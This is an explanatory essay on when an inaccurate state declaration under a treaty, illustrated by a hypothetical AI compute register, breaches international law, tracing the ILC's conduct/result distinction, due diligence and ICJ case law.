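# When an Inaccurate Treaty Declaration Is a Breach: Obligations of Conduct and of Result in Reporting Duties

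## The question, the terms and an example

Many treaties oblige states to report facts about themselves, such as how many missiles they hold, what their chemical plants produce or how much greenhouse gas they emit. The other parties use these declarations to judge whether the treaty is working, and if the treaty provides for inspectors, they start from the declared figures. Some declarations turn out to be wrong. The state may have lied, or it may have passed on somebody else's mistake. Lawyers then have to decide whether the wrong figure is itself a breach, or whether the state is in breach only if it took too little care in producing it.

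The question bears on AI because several proposed agreements would have states declare their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Suppose a state declares too few chips. Does the error alone put it in breach, or must it also have failed to make a diligent effort to count them? If any error is a breach, a government that counted honestly and carefully can still violate the treaty because one company gave it a wrong figure. If only carelessness is a breach, a government that wants to hide chips can claim that it relied on what the company reported, and its treaty partners have to show that this is false without being able to see inside its ministries.

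### Obligations of result and of conduct

A party breaks an obligation of result when the required outcome does not come about, however hard the party tried. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of this kind. If the parcel has not arrived by then, the courier has broken the promise, even if the van was in good order and the driver set off early. The law may excuse a courier cut off by a flood, but the courier needs that excuse only because the parcel did not arrive on time.

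An obligation of conduct, which French law calls an obligation of means, is a duty to use the available means to pursue an outcome. A doctor, for example, must treat a patient competently but does not have to cure them. If the patient dies, the death alone does not show whether the doctor did wrong. That depends on how the tests the doctor ordered, and the doctor's response to the results, compare with what a competent doctor would have done. In international law, the standard of care for that comparison is due diligence.

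A treaty could put a duty to declare chips in either form. "Each party shall submit an accurate register of its AI chips" resembles the courier's promise. "Each party shall take all reasonable steps to ensure that its register is accurate" resembles the doctor's. Both clauses require the same document, and the choice between them matters in practice only when a figure is wrong. Real clauses can be much harder to classify than these two, and the International Court of Justice had to sort several treaty duties into the two kinds in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

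### Breach, attribution and fault

The Articles on State Responsibility set out the general rules on when a state is responsible for a wrong. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, adopted them in 2001. The printed volume with the full commentary is International Law Commission (2007). Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it.

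Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or omission as the state's own. A state can act only through people, so the law has to settle whose conduct counts as the state's. Under article 4 the conduct of every state organ counts, and the Commission drew no line between central and local government, or between senior and junior officials acting in their official capacity. The conduct of private persons and companies does not become the state's merely because they hold its nationality or operate on its territory. A state can still be responsible for its own failure to deal with what private parties do. In the commentary's example, a crowd seizes an embassy, and the host state is responsible for failing to protect the embassy or to regain control of it, though not for the seizure itself.

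When a ministry files a register of chips, the filing is an act of the state, but a company's bad bookkeeping ordinarily is not. A wrong declaration will often involve both, so anyone alleging a breach has to specify which conduct they mean.

To establish a breach, one compares what the state did with what the obligation required. The Commission deliberately gave no general answer on whether fault enters into that comparison. Some obligations depend on a state of mind. Under the Genocide Convention, killing members of a group is genocide only if there is an intent to destroy the group as such. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. Other obligations can be breached whatever the state knew or intended. If a treaty requires its parties to enact a uniform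 law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties need not show that the failure did them any damage.

The Commission wrote in its commentary that, unless the obligation itself requires a mental element, only the act of the state matters, "independently of any intention". This sentence covers only intention, and a state can be careless without intending anything, so it does not establish that every wrong declaration is automatically a breach, as a treaty partner might argue. On negligence and want of due diligence, the Commission stated explicitly that the Articles contain neither a general rule nor a presumption in favour of one standard over another. The standard depends on the "primary" obligation, the Commission's term for the duty itself as opposed to the rules on what follows from breaking it. For a declaration of compute, this is the treaty clause that requires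 the declaration.

Both states therefore have to argue from the clause. The accusing state cannot claim that international law is strict unless a treaty relaxes it, nor can the accused state claim that international law always requires proof of negligence.

The accused state also cannot excuse itself by citing its own legislation. Under article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is wrongful, so conduct that domestic law allowed, or even required, can still breach a treaty. If domestic secrecy rules kept a ministry from checking a company's figures, those rules would not by themselves make an otherwise wrongful declaration lawful. They might still matter as facts, for instance if the treaty measured a state's effort partly by the laws it had passed.

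A state that breaches an international obligation incurs state responsibility, which can include a duty to make reparation. The breach can also allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are measures against the wrongdoer that would otherwise be unlawful. The outcome of a dispute over a few thousand chips could therefore determine whether one state may lawfully suspend its own obligations towards another.

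### What a compute register would contain

A compute register is the list of AI chips and their locations that a state would submit under a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines the layers of hardware involved. An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100, sits on a circuit board with memory and other components. Several boards go into a server, racks of connected servers make up a cluster, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. The proposals generally count chips, because counting servers would also require assuming how many chips each one held.

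*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech version that would need no new hardware. Each country reports where its AI data centres are, identifies and counts the chips in them and keeps the list up to date. Inspectors visit the sites to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is present. Entries under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cover the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Because chips differ greatly in power, a register that covers several models also needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

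Treaty designers are drawn to compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large-scale AI development needs big, detectable installations, that computing resources can be measured, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise find chips easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Computing resources can therefore be counted, but a government does not necessarily have the count.

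Most of the figures would have to come from companies. Millions of AI-relevant chips already existed in 2025, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports no known central tracking of them apart from public estimates, which are often very uncertain. The people who run a data hall are the ones who know what hardware it contains. Scher and colleagues therefore rely primarily on owners' reports and check them against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a registry of chip production and sales, would have inspectors compare its entries with customs and shipping documents and with purchase data from large users. A state's national reporting system consists of the laws, audits and checks it uses to collect the figures it declares.

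A number in the register would start with a technician, who installs a chip and records it in the company's asset database. The company later sends the database total to the ministry, which adds it to other companies' totals and files the sum. If the technician's entry is missing, every later total will be wrong, and rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal the error. To find it, somebody has to compare the total with a record that did not come from that database, or count the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a related point about AI developers who document their own systems for regulators, saying that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

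### No treaty requires such a register yet

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force requires states to declare AI compute. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but not counting or declaring chips.

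The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work. This shared principle is much less specific than an inventory.

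Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Of its four proposed guardrails, the one on disclosure comes closest to a reporting duty. Governments and the public would learn about the risks, and developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. This openness would come mainly from companies, and the guardrail includes no duty on states to declare their chips. The compact is also still a proposal. Scher and colleagues said bluntly that the political will for their own, much more demanding draft did not yet exist.

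### The example of State A

There is no real compute declaration to examine, so the example here is invented. State A has joined a treaty that requires each party to submit a compute register. Its ministry declares 412,000 H100 chips across the country. The register lists 24,000 of these at one privately run data centre. Inspectors visit the site and count 26,200.

The register is therefore 2,200 chips short, which is 9.2% of the figure declared for the site and 0.53% of the figure declared for the country. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues mention, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the missing chips would have cost close to $69 million.

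The example has three versions. The declared figures and the inspectors' count are the same in each, and only the events that led to the declaration differ.

In the first version of the example, the operator's asset database omitted chips that the operator leased, so the total it gave the ministry was too low. Comparing that total with the country's import records would have shown the gap.

**Version two.** The operator forged its records. A competent audit examined them before the ministry filed the register, and the forgeries passed.

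**Version three.** Officials at the ministry doubted the operator's figure. They filed it anyway.

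## What the International Law Commission decided about conduct and result

The International Law Commission worked on state responsibility for more than forty years before it adopted the Articles in 2001, so lawyers arguing over State A's register would find plenty to quote in its records. Some of that material would mislead them, because in 1977 the Commission gave "conduct" and "result" meanings close to the reverse of today's. A quotation from that period can therefore support the wrong side.

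### Where the two terms came from

The courier and the doctor illustrate a distinction that René Demogue, a French professor of civil law, set out in the 1920s. Demogue was concerned with proof in contract disputes. A party who had been promised an outcome needed to show only that it had not been achieved, while a party who had been promised care had to prove carelessness.

International lawyers had by then made their own distinction between obligations of conduct and of result. International Law Commission (1978), which contains the 1977 drafts, traces it to two earlier writers. In 1899, Heinrich Triepel distinguished the domestic laws that international law directly orders a state to pass from those that a state merely needs to meet its duties. Donato Donati turned this contrast into a general principle in 1906. Both were interested in how far international law reaches inside a government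 and whether it dictates the steps or leaves them to the state, rather than in how hard a state had to try.

The Italian jurist Roberto Ago prepared the Commission's drafts on state responsibility as its special rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a topic. His drafts followed Triepel and Donati in substance but used Demogue's terms. The Commission warned in a footnote that an obligation of conduct in international law would not always be one in civil law, and that likening the two too closely could cause confusion.

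### Ago's three draft articles

The Commission provisionally adopted draft articles 20 and 21 in 1977 and draft article 23 in 1978. Each set out a test for the breach of one kind of duty.

Draft article 20 covered obligations of conduct, by which the Commission meant duties to do or refrain from something specified in the rule itself. A treaty might require its parties to enact an annexed sales law word for word, or require a defeated state to demolish certain fortifications. A tribunal would find a breach if the state's conduct fell short of what the rule prescribed, whether or not harm followed. The Commission gave the example of a treaty that requires states to make harmful child labour punishable by law. A state without such a law is in breach even if no child in the country does such work.

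Draft article 21 covered obligations of result, which left the state free to choose its means. A tribunal would compare the required result with what the state finally achieved. The Commission relied partly on a statement the Swiss government had made before a codification conference in 1930. Switzerland had said that failure to enact a law can itself be a breach if the treaty expressly requires that law, but that otherwise a missing law does not matter so long as the state can fulfil its obligation by other means.

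Draft article 23 dealt with duties to prevent an event, such as an attack on an embassy. Ago treated prevention as a special kind of result. There was no breach until the event happened, however lax the guard had been. The state's conduct also had to have failed to prevent the event, and the commentary made clear that the duty was not absolute.

Suppose State A's treaty required its ministry to compare every operator's figure with import records before filing. Under draft article 20, skipping the comparison would be a breach even if the operator's figure later proved correct. If the treaty instead required the register to match the hardware, whatever the method of counting, draft article 21 would apply, and the missing 2,200 chips would put State A in breach in every version of the example. A duty to prevent false entries would fall under draft article 23, and State A would then have its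 best chance of a defence in the version where the operator's forgeries passed a competent audit.

### How the old vocabulary misleads

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations obliges a host state to take "all appropriate steps" to protect an embassy. In 1977 the International Law Commission cited this clause as an example of an obligation of result, because the host state chooses the steps. A lawyer today would call it an obligation of conduct, because the host state must try to protect the embassy but does not guarantee that nobody will break in.

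The same reversal would affect clauses about a compute register. The three clauses below are invented.

| Clause | Label in the terms of 1977 | Label today |
|---|---|---|
| "The ministry shall compare every operator's figure with import records before filing." | Conduct, because the clause prescribes the step | Result, because omitting the step is a breach however hard the ministry tried |
| "Each party shall take all reasonable steps to ensure that its register is accurate." | Result, because the party chooses the steps | Conduct, because the party owes only an effort |
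| "Each party shall submit an accurate register." | Result as regards accuracy, because the party chooses how to count | Result |

Under draft article 20, any failure to do what an obligation of conduct prescribed was a direct breach, and a tribunal needed to find nothing else. A 1977 passage on these obligations would therefore weaken State A's case if its lawyers quoted it to argue that an honest effort was enough. The accusing state could make the opposite mistake by citing the old examples of obligations of result, since several of them are duties to take appropriate measures, which lawyers now judge by effort.

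### Whether a correction could have prevented a breach

The second paragraph of draft article 21 would help State A if it were still available. It applied when a state's first conduct had produced the wrong situation but the obligation still allowed the state to reach the required result, or an equivalent one, by acting differently later. The state was then in breach only if its later conduct also failed to achieve either result.

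If the ministry filed a corrected register a week after the inspectors counted 26,200 chips, and the treaty allowed State A to achieve accuracy late, State A would never have been in breach. The paragraph contained no test of honesty, so it could have protected even officials who doubted the operator's figure and filed it anyway.

The outcome would have depended on whether the treaty allowed the state to achieve the required result later. The Commission conceded that treaties rarely address this expressly, and it expected lawyers to work out the answer from the treaty as a whole and its purpose. Two of its examples concern tax. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state may not tax imported products more heavily than similar domestic ones. The Commission considered that a state still achieves equal treatment if its officials overcharge an importer and it later refunds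 the money. It took a different view of a diplomat's exemption from tax, because the exemption exists so that the diplomat can work unhindered, and a refund does not undo the hindrance.

A compute register could resemble either case. If the parties mainly want a reliable inventory in the long run, a correction gives them one, much as a refund gives the importer equal treatment. But parties may also plan around a declared figure from the day they receive it. They would then have relied on the figure of 24,000 chips for months, and a later correction would not change what they had done. The diplomat's case seems closer if a treaty's parties exchange figures so that they can act on them.

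James Crawford, who became special rapporteur in 1997, thought the paragraph harmful because it wavered between two positions. Under the first, a state's later conduct could retroactively cancel its breach. Crawford found this unacceptable and gave the example of a state that violates a human right and then pays compensation. The 1977 commentary contained a very similar case, in which a state that had arbitrarily detained someone could satisfy its obligation by compensating the victim. Under the second position, a state commits no breach if it corrects the situation before its time to act runs out. Nobody disputed this, and Crawford saw no need for an article about it.

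Constantin Economides, a Greek member, thought the paragraph could still be useful outside human rights. He imagined a state that has guaranteed its neighbour a quantity of water from an international river, cuts the supply, and then provides an equivalent amount from another river. He thought the state would bear no responsibility. State A's case is harder because, although water from another river may fully replace what the neighbour lost, parties who receive the true number of chips in June still did not have it in January.

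The Commission left the paragraph out of the Articles it adopted in 2001. If State A corrects its declaration within a period the treaty allows for corrections, there may still be no breach, because State A has done what the treaty required in time. If it files the correction after that period, or if the treaty allows no such period, the correction does not undo any breach that has already occurred, but it can end a continuing breach and form part of the reparation that State A owes.

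### The case for deleting the articles

In his second report, in 1999, Crawford recommended that the Commission delete draft articles 20, 21 and 23. He also offered a shorter text in square brackets, in case members wanted to keep some version of them. Members were divided over the proposal when they debated it on 12 May (International Law Commission, *Summary record of the 2571st meeting*, 1999).

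Crawford's main argument was that the distinction belonged with the primary rules, which create states' duties and determine their type, rather than in the Articles, which contain secondary rules governing responsibility in general. A duty therefore still had to be interpreted, even after it was called one of conduct or of result. Many duties also mixed the two or fitted neither.

Crawford had searched hard for court decisions that used the distinction but found few. In the *ELSI* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1989, Judge Schwebel referred to draft articles 20 and 21 in a dissent, but this had no effect on the majority's decision. Crawford also called draft article 20 "logically void". It provided, in effect, that a state breaches a duty to act in a certain way when it does not act in that way.

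The French scholar Pierre-Marie Dupuy had also criticised the classification, calling it "too rigid and too approximate" to be of use. The commentary of 1977 supports the charge that it was too approximate. The Commission had classed both a duty to copy a uniform law word for word and a duty to enact "any legislation necessary" to punish war crimes as obligations of conduct, although the second leaves a parliament a great deal of choice. Dupuy suggested speaking instead of an "obligation to endeavour" and an "obligation to achieve", which might also help to determine when a breach begins. State A could breach a duty to endeavour while its ministry was still collecting figures, but it could breach a duty to achieve an accurate register only when the register fell due.

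Jean Combacau, whom Crawford cited in his report, had described obligations of conduct as those where the state cannot be sure of the outcome but can strive for it by the specified means. Ago's test had been how precise the instruction was, which left out this uncertainty about the outcome. Combacau's account is closer to Demogue's example of the doctor, who cannot promise a cure.

Several members wanted to keep the articles. Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao of India said that they had helped him grasp the subject, and argued that the distinction mattered to developing countries, which do not all have the same means of achieving a required result. Crawford replied that deletion would take nothing from those countries, because whether a state's limited means counted in its favour had always depended on how the particular duty was interpreted, and the draft articles did not deal with that question.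 His reply is correct on this limited point, but it also means that a poorer party to a compute treaty cannot assume that its small inspectorate will excuse a wrong register, and must find support for that argument in the treaty.

Peter Tomka of Slovakia pointed out that the three articles were meant to determine when a state had breached each type of obligation, and that judges might need to classify a duty for that purpose. Bruno Simma of Germany agreed that the distinction helped interpret primary rules, but he considered its value "cognitive rather than normative" and so thought it belonged in the commentary, not the text. He also remarked that the reversal of meaning had gone unnoticed for many years, and suggested that the Commission take a more serious interest in comparative law.

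Commission members disagreed about whether duties of prevention were obligations of conduct or of result. Raul Goco of the Philippines described draft article 23 as establishing another type of obligation of result, while Sreenivasa Rao said that lawyers usually regarded duties of prevention as obligations of conduct. Goco's view was consistent with Ago's scheme, but current usage matches Sreenivasa Rao's.

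Economides said that many states wrongly believed an obligation of conduct could never make them responsible. To warn them, he proposed that the general article on breach mention the type of obligation as well as its origin.

### What the 2001 Articles kept

The Commission dropped the three draft articles but kept something close to the warning that Economides wanted. Under article 12 of the final text, a state is in breach when its act does not conform to what an obligation requires, whatever the obligation's "origin or character". The Commission's commentary explains "character" partly through the distinction between obligations of conduct and of result. A state that owes only an effort can therefore be just as responsible for carelessness as another state is for failing to deliver a promised result.

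In the same passage of the commentary, the Commission wrote that the distinction between obligations of conduct and of result "may assist in ascertaining when a breach has occurred", but that other classifications exist and this one has no direct consequences under the Articles.

The Commission illustrated this with *Colozza*, a 1985 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. An Italian court had tried Colozza in his absence, without actual notice to him, and sentenced him to six years in prison. He had no later chance to contest the conviction. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as requiring a result and left the means to Italy. The Commission noted that the Court still examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective, rather than simply observing that Colozza never got his hearing, and that the distinction between obligations of conduct and of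 result did not decide the case.

*Colozza* gives both sides in a dispute over a register reason to be cautious. Even if the accusing state persuades a tribunal that accuracy is an obligation of result, the tribunal may still ask what the ministry did to check its figures. But State A cannot count on the tribunal doing so, because the Commission was describing how one court had reasoned about one right. It did not say that effort is a defence whenever a treaty requires a result.

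The Articles leave fault to the primary rule, and the commentary to article 2 adds that the standard depends essentially on that rule's object and purpose. The parties can therefore argue about purpose as well as wording. The accusing state can say that a register exists so that others can rely on its figures, which favours a strict reading. If the text supports it, State A can answer that the treaty's purpose is to build national reporting systems that improve over time.

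Article 14 also retains a trace of draft article 23. Under that article, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. The Commission explained that such duties usually require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures, but not to guarantee that the event will not happen. So when the event occurs, whether the state has breached its duty usually depends on the measures it took.

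### The articles on transboundary harm

In 2001 the Commission also adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, such as factory pollution that crosses a border. Under article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. As UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* explains, this is an obligation of conduct, so the state must use its best efforts but need not guarantee that no harm will occur.

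The wording is almost identical to the embassy clause, which the Commission had called an obligation of result 24 years earlier. By 2001 the Commission was using "conduct" in Demogue's sense.

Drafters can use article 3 as a model for wording a duty of effort, but it is weaker support for reading a duty to declare as one of effort. The article allows for the fact that a government cannot fully control whether a chemical tank leaks. But a government writes and signs its own register, though it may depend on companies for the contents. To rely on article 3, State A must first show that its treaty requires it to take measures, not to deliver correct information.

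### Due diligence returns to the agenda

The Articles contain no general account of due diligence. Penelope Ridings, a member of the Commission from New Zealand, proposed it as a separate topic in 2024. In *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) traced the duty to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the protection of foreigners. On 30 May 2025 the Commission added "Due diligence in international law" to its programme and appointed Ridings special rapporteur, and the General Assembly took note of this in December.

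Ridings's first report, UN document A/CN.4/792, is dated 4 March 2026. According to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026), it covers method and terminology, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later reports. It also discusses what form the Commission's final text might take. The Commission is still working on the topic.

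Whether due diligence can be a duty in its own right is an open question. In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings discussed the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change. The Court may have allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or it may have confined due diligence to a standard attached to some other obligation. The answer could matter to State A. If due diligence is only a standard, the accusing state has to find an obligation to which it attaches, most obviously the declaration clause. A general duty might let the accusing state complain of carelessness even if the clause does not mention care, but it would still have to show that a wrong register harmed its rights or interests.

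The Commission debated the report in July 2026. In a speech on 6 July, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) drew attention to a paradox Ridings had identified, that due diligence appears to be oriented towards results but operates as a standard of conduct. States exercise diligence to prevent harm or protect somebody, but a court judges them by what they did.

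Oyarzábal thought the paradox was only apparent. He argued that once the primary rule establishes what diligence requires, performing that conduct becomes the relevant result, so a court that asks whether the state met the standard answers both questions at once. This works, but it changes the meaning of "result". In the version with the forged records, the result in Oyarzábal's sense might be a competent audit, which State A carried out, even though the other parties did not get the correct number of chips, which is the result they care about. His argument therefore does not turn a duty of diligence into a guarantee of accuracy, and the accusing state would misuse it by claiming that it does.

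Oyarzábal also asked Ridings to clarify whether due diligence belongs purely to primary obligations or also bears on attribution. He agreed with her that it was too early to take a categorical position on whether due diligence is a primary obligation or a secondary rule. He warned against using environmental law as a template for other fields, although it has the most developed practice. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had tried to find a method that worked across fields and ended because it could not find one. The warning applies directly to compute declarations, since a lawyer looking for an existing standard of care will find most of the material in cases about pollution and climate.

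The Commission issued its annual report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026). The report then went to the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, where governments comment on the Commission's work. *Report of the International Law Commission* (Sixth Committee, 2026) lists four meetings on the item between 26 and 28 October. Ridings wrote on her website (*International Law Commission*) that states and relevant international organisations had been asked for examples of state practice to help with her second report. Governments that already file declarations under other treaties could supply some, and their examples might bear more directly on reporting duties than the topic's environmental sources do.

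### What a lawyer can cite

The safest authority is the 2001 Articles with their commentaries. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments, but the whole Commission adopted them. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) explains that a text has special weight when it expresses the position of the Commission as a whole rather than the views of individual members. A lawyer can cite articles 2 and 12 to direct a tribunal to the wording and purpose of the declaration clause, but these articles do not establish that every wrong declaration is a breach or that an honest mistake never is.

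The 1977 and 1978 drafts show how the Commission's thinking developed. Anyone who quotes them should first translate the terms and add that the Commission later removed the articles. State A cannot cite the second paragraph of draft article 21 as current law to show that its correction cancelled a breach. It would need a clause in its own treaty that allows corrections, or some other sign that the parties meant to accept late corrections.

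Article 3 on transboundary harm is good authority for what "all appropriate measures" means in its own field. If a compute treaty used the same phrase, State A could fairly argue that the drafters knew its established meaning. If the treaty instead required an accurate register, Article 3 would not help State A.

Ridings's report and the speeches of July 2026 are evidence that lawyers still disagree about the legal character of due diligence. They do not yet contain a rule that the Commission has adopted, and Oyarzábal's answer to the paradox remains the view of one member.

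## How courts decide which kind of duty a reporting clause imposes

The International Law Commission left the choice between conduct and result to the rule that creates each duty, so a court judging State A's register would begin by interpreting the declaration clause. The International Court of Justice did this for a group of reporting duties in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, and held that publishing an emissions inventory is an obligation of result. It did not decide whether a state achieves that result if it publishes the inventory on time but with a wrong number, and State A's case would depend on the answer.

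The judges adopted the opinion unanimously, but it does not bind states. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that advisory opinions often clarify law that does bind states, and expects government advisers to take this one seriously. The Court answered in general terms and did not assess any particular state. A year later, Papadaki, in *In a general manner*, listed the scope of those answers among the less explored aspects of the opinion. Lawyers for either side can use the Court's tests, but the opinion does not apply them to a state that filed an inaccurate figure.

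### Reading one provision at a time

The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (United Nations, 2025) follows the method of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The Court treats these steps as a single operation, so a party cannot rely only on the dictionary meaning of one word.

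Later agreements could matter a good deal to State A. The parties to the climate treaties meet regularly, and the Court accepted that some of their decisions express an agreement on what the treaties mean. It relied on two such decisions, from 2021 and 2023, to conclude that 1.5°C is the parties' primary temperature goal, although the Paris Agreement also mentions "well below 2°C". If the parties to a compute treaty later agreed on a counting manual, a court might likewise use it to decide what a register has to contain.

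Governments disagreed in their arguments to the Court about whether the Paris Agreement imposes obligations of conduct or of result. In paragraph 175, the judges called the distinction useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one". Some duties have features of both kinds, and some provisions do not readily fit either label, so each has to be examined on its own terms. In 1999, James Crawford could find few decisions that used the distinction, but by 2025 the Court could cite its own judgments from 2007, 2010 and 2022.

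The Court also rejected the idea that one kind of duty is automatically more onerous than the other. An obligation of result can be easy to meet, such as sending a letter by a fixed date, while an obligation of conduct, such as doing everything in one's power to cut emissions, may be very hard. State A therefore gains little by arguing that its parliament would never have accepted anything as onerous as an obligation of result.

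One treaty can contain both kinds, as the Court had already observed in 1997 in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks on the Danube that would generate power, improve navigation, control floods and protect the natural environment. In paragraph 135 of its judgment, the Court said that the two states had accepted "obligations of conduct, obligations of performance, and obligations of result" to achieve these aims. It did not explain what an obligation of performance was. When it quoted the phrase in 2025, it went on to describe the duties before it as obligations of conduct and result, so the extra category has had little effect. A compute treaty could likewise contain both kinds. If it obliged its parties to file a register every January and to use their best efforts to help poorer parties set up audits, State A could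 not claim that the best-efforts wording also applied to the register.

The word "shall" helps show whether a reporting clause is binding, but not which kind of duty it imposes. The Court relied on "shall" when it held that the reporting duties in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change are legally binding, and it then classified some of those duties as obligations of conduct and others as obligations of result. It even read "will" as prescriptive in a Paris Agreement provision on the content of national pledges, although some governments had argued that the word was only hortatory.

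### Inventories and pledges

The greenhouse gas inventory is the closest parallel in the opinion to a compute register. Under Article 4 of the Framework Convention, every party must develop, periodically update, publish and make available a national inventory of its emissions, "using comparable methodologies". In paragraph 203 the Court classified this duty as an obligation of result, and it did the same for the duties to formulate and publish national climate programmes and to communicate information to the conference of the parties. But it classified a duty to cooperate in developing and spreading cleaner technologies as an obligation of conduct, because that duty requires only best efforts.

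The Court added that these obligations of result also prescribe some of the means. The treaty refers to the methods for preparing an inventory as well as to the inventory itself, and the Court treated both as parts of one result. A state therefore cannot satisfy the duty with an inventory prepared by whatever method it chooses.

In paragraph 208 the Court set out the usual tests for breach. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, and an obligation of result if it fails to bring about the result. The Court then qualified the second test. Some states must "adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" to limit emissions, which the Court regarded as an obligation of result. These policies and measures must be able to achieve the required goal, so a state that adopts them as a mere formality has not performed its duty.

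The European Court of Human Rights had reasoned similarly in *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), which concerned a man convicted in his absence. Italian law allowed Colozza a late appeal, but the appeal court could rehear the merits only if it found that officials had broken the rules on serving documents or on declaring him a fugitive. Colozza also had to prove that he had not been evading justice. The Court held that a person in his position must not carry that burden and that the remedy had to be effective, so a remedy that existed only formally did not achieve the required result. Because the case concerned a human right rather than a report, it gives the accusing state only an analogy. A register filled with invented numbers would nevertheless have the same fault as Colozza's appeal, because it would exist without serving its purpose under the treaty.

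In paragraphs 234 to 236 of its 2025 opinion, the Court applied its point about formality to documents. The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain successive national pledges, called nationally determined contributions, that set out the climate action it intends to take. The Court described this duty as a procedural obligation of result, and described the duties to communicate a pledge every five years, register it and account for it in the same way. A state that omits any of these steps is in breach, and completing them only as a formality is not compliance either, because the Court considered the content of the pledge "equally relevant".

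The Court held that states have limited discretion over what a pledge contains and must exercise due diligence in setting that content, to a standard it called stringent. It did not ask whether the state had reached some correct figure. Foster makes the same distinction, classifying the duties to prepare, communicate and maintain pledges as obligations of result, and the requirements for how a state prepares them as obligations of conduct. A single document can therefore fall under both kinds of duty, since the state must deliver it and must also make its best effort on the content.

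The Court's two tests are also similar in places. Policies that a state owes as a result must be "able to achieve" the goal, while the measures it must pursue to fulfil its pledge, which it owes only as conduct, must be "reasonably capable of achieving" that pledge. A judge could apply either phrase to the same climate law and reach the same answer. The Court has also not been entirely consistent in how it applies the labels. Its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* called a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory measures an obligation of conduct. In 2025 the Court cited that paragraph as an earlier use of the distinction, but classified the duty to adopt policies and take measures as one of result, without explaining the difference. Neither side in a dispute over a register should therefore rely on the label alone.

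### Duties to tell somebody something

*Pulp Mills* is more helpful on the simpler question of what happens when a state fails to pass on information. The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty requires a party planning works liable to affect the river to inform a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. Uruguay nevertheless authorised two pulp mills on the bank, over strenuous Argentine objections (Payne 2010).

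In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, the ICJ held that Uruguay had breached its duty by not informing CARU before it issued the first environmental authorisations. The Court did not label this duty as one of conduct or of result, but it treated it as one of result. It looked at whether Uruguay had got the information to CARU before the authorisation, and did not ask how hard Uruguayan officials had tried to send it. The companies behind the mills had given CARU some information, but the Court held that this could not replace the notice that the state itself owed. On this reasoning, if an operator in State A had told the inspectors directly about its leased chips, the ministry could not claim to have declared them.

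The purpose of the duty affected what Uruguay had to provide. CARU needed enough information to make a preliminary judgment on whether the works might cause significant damage to the other party, while the plans could still change. A late or empty notice would have defeated that purpose. But the Court did not require the information to be complete at that stage, and the case did not require it to consider a notice that arrived on time but contained a mistake.

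In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the ICJ (2010) found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, but that authorising the mill that went into operation had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river. The Court refused to treat the failure to inform as proof of pollution. Argentina had asked for the mill to be dismantled, but the Court considered this an inappropriate remedy for a procedural breach. By thirteen votes to one, it decided that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction, the form of reparation for injury that cannot be measured in money.

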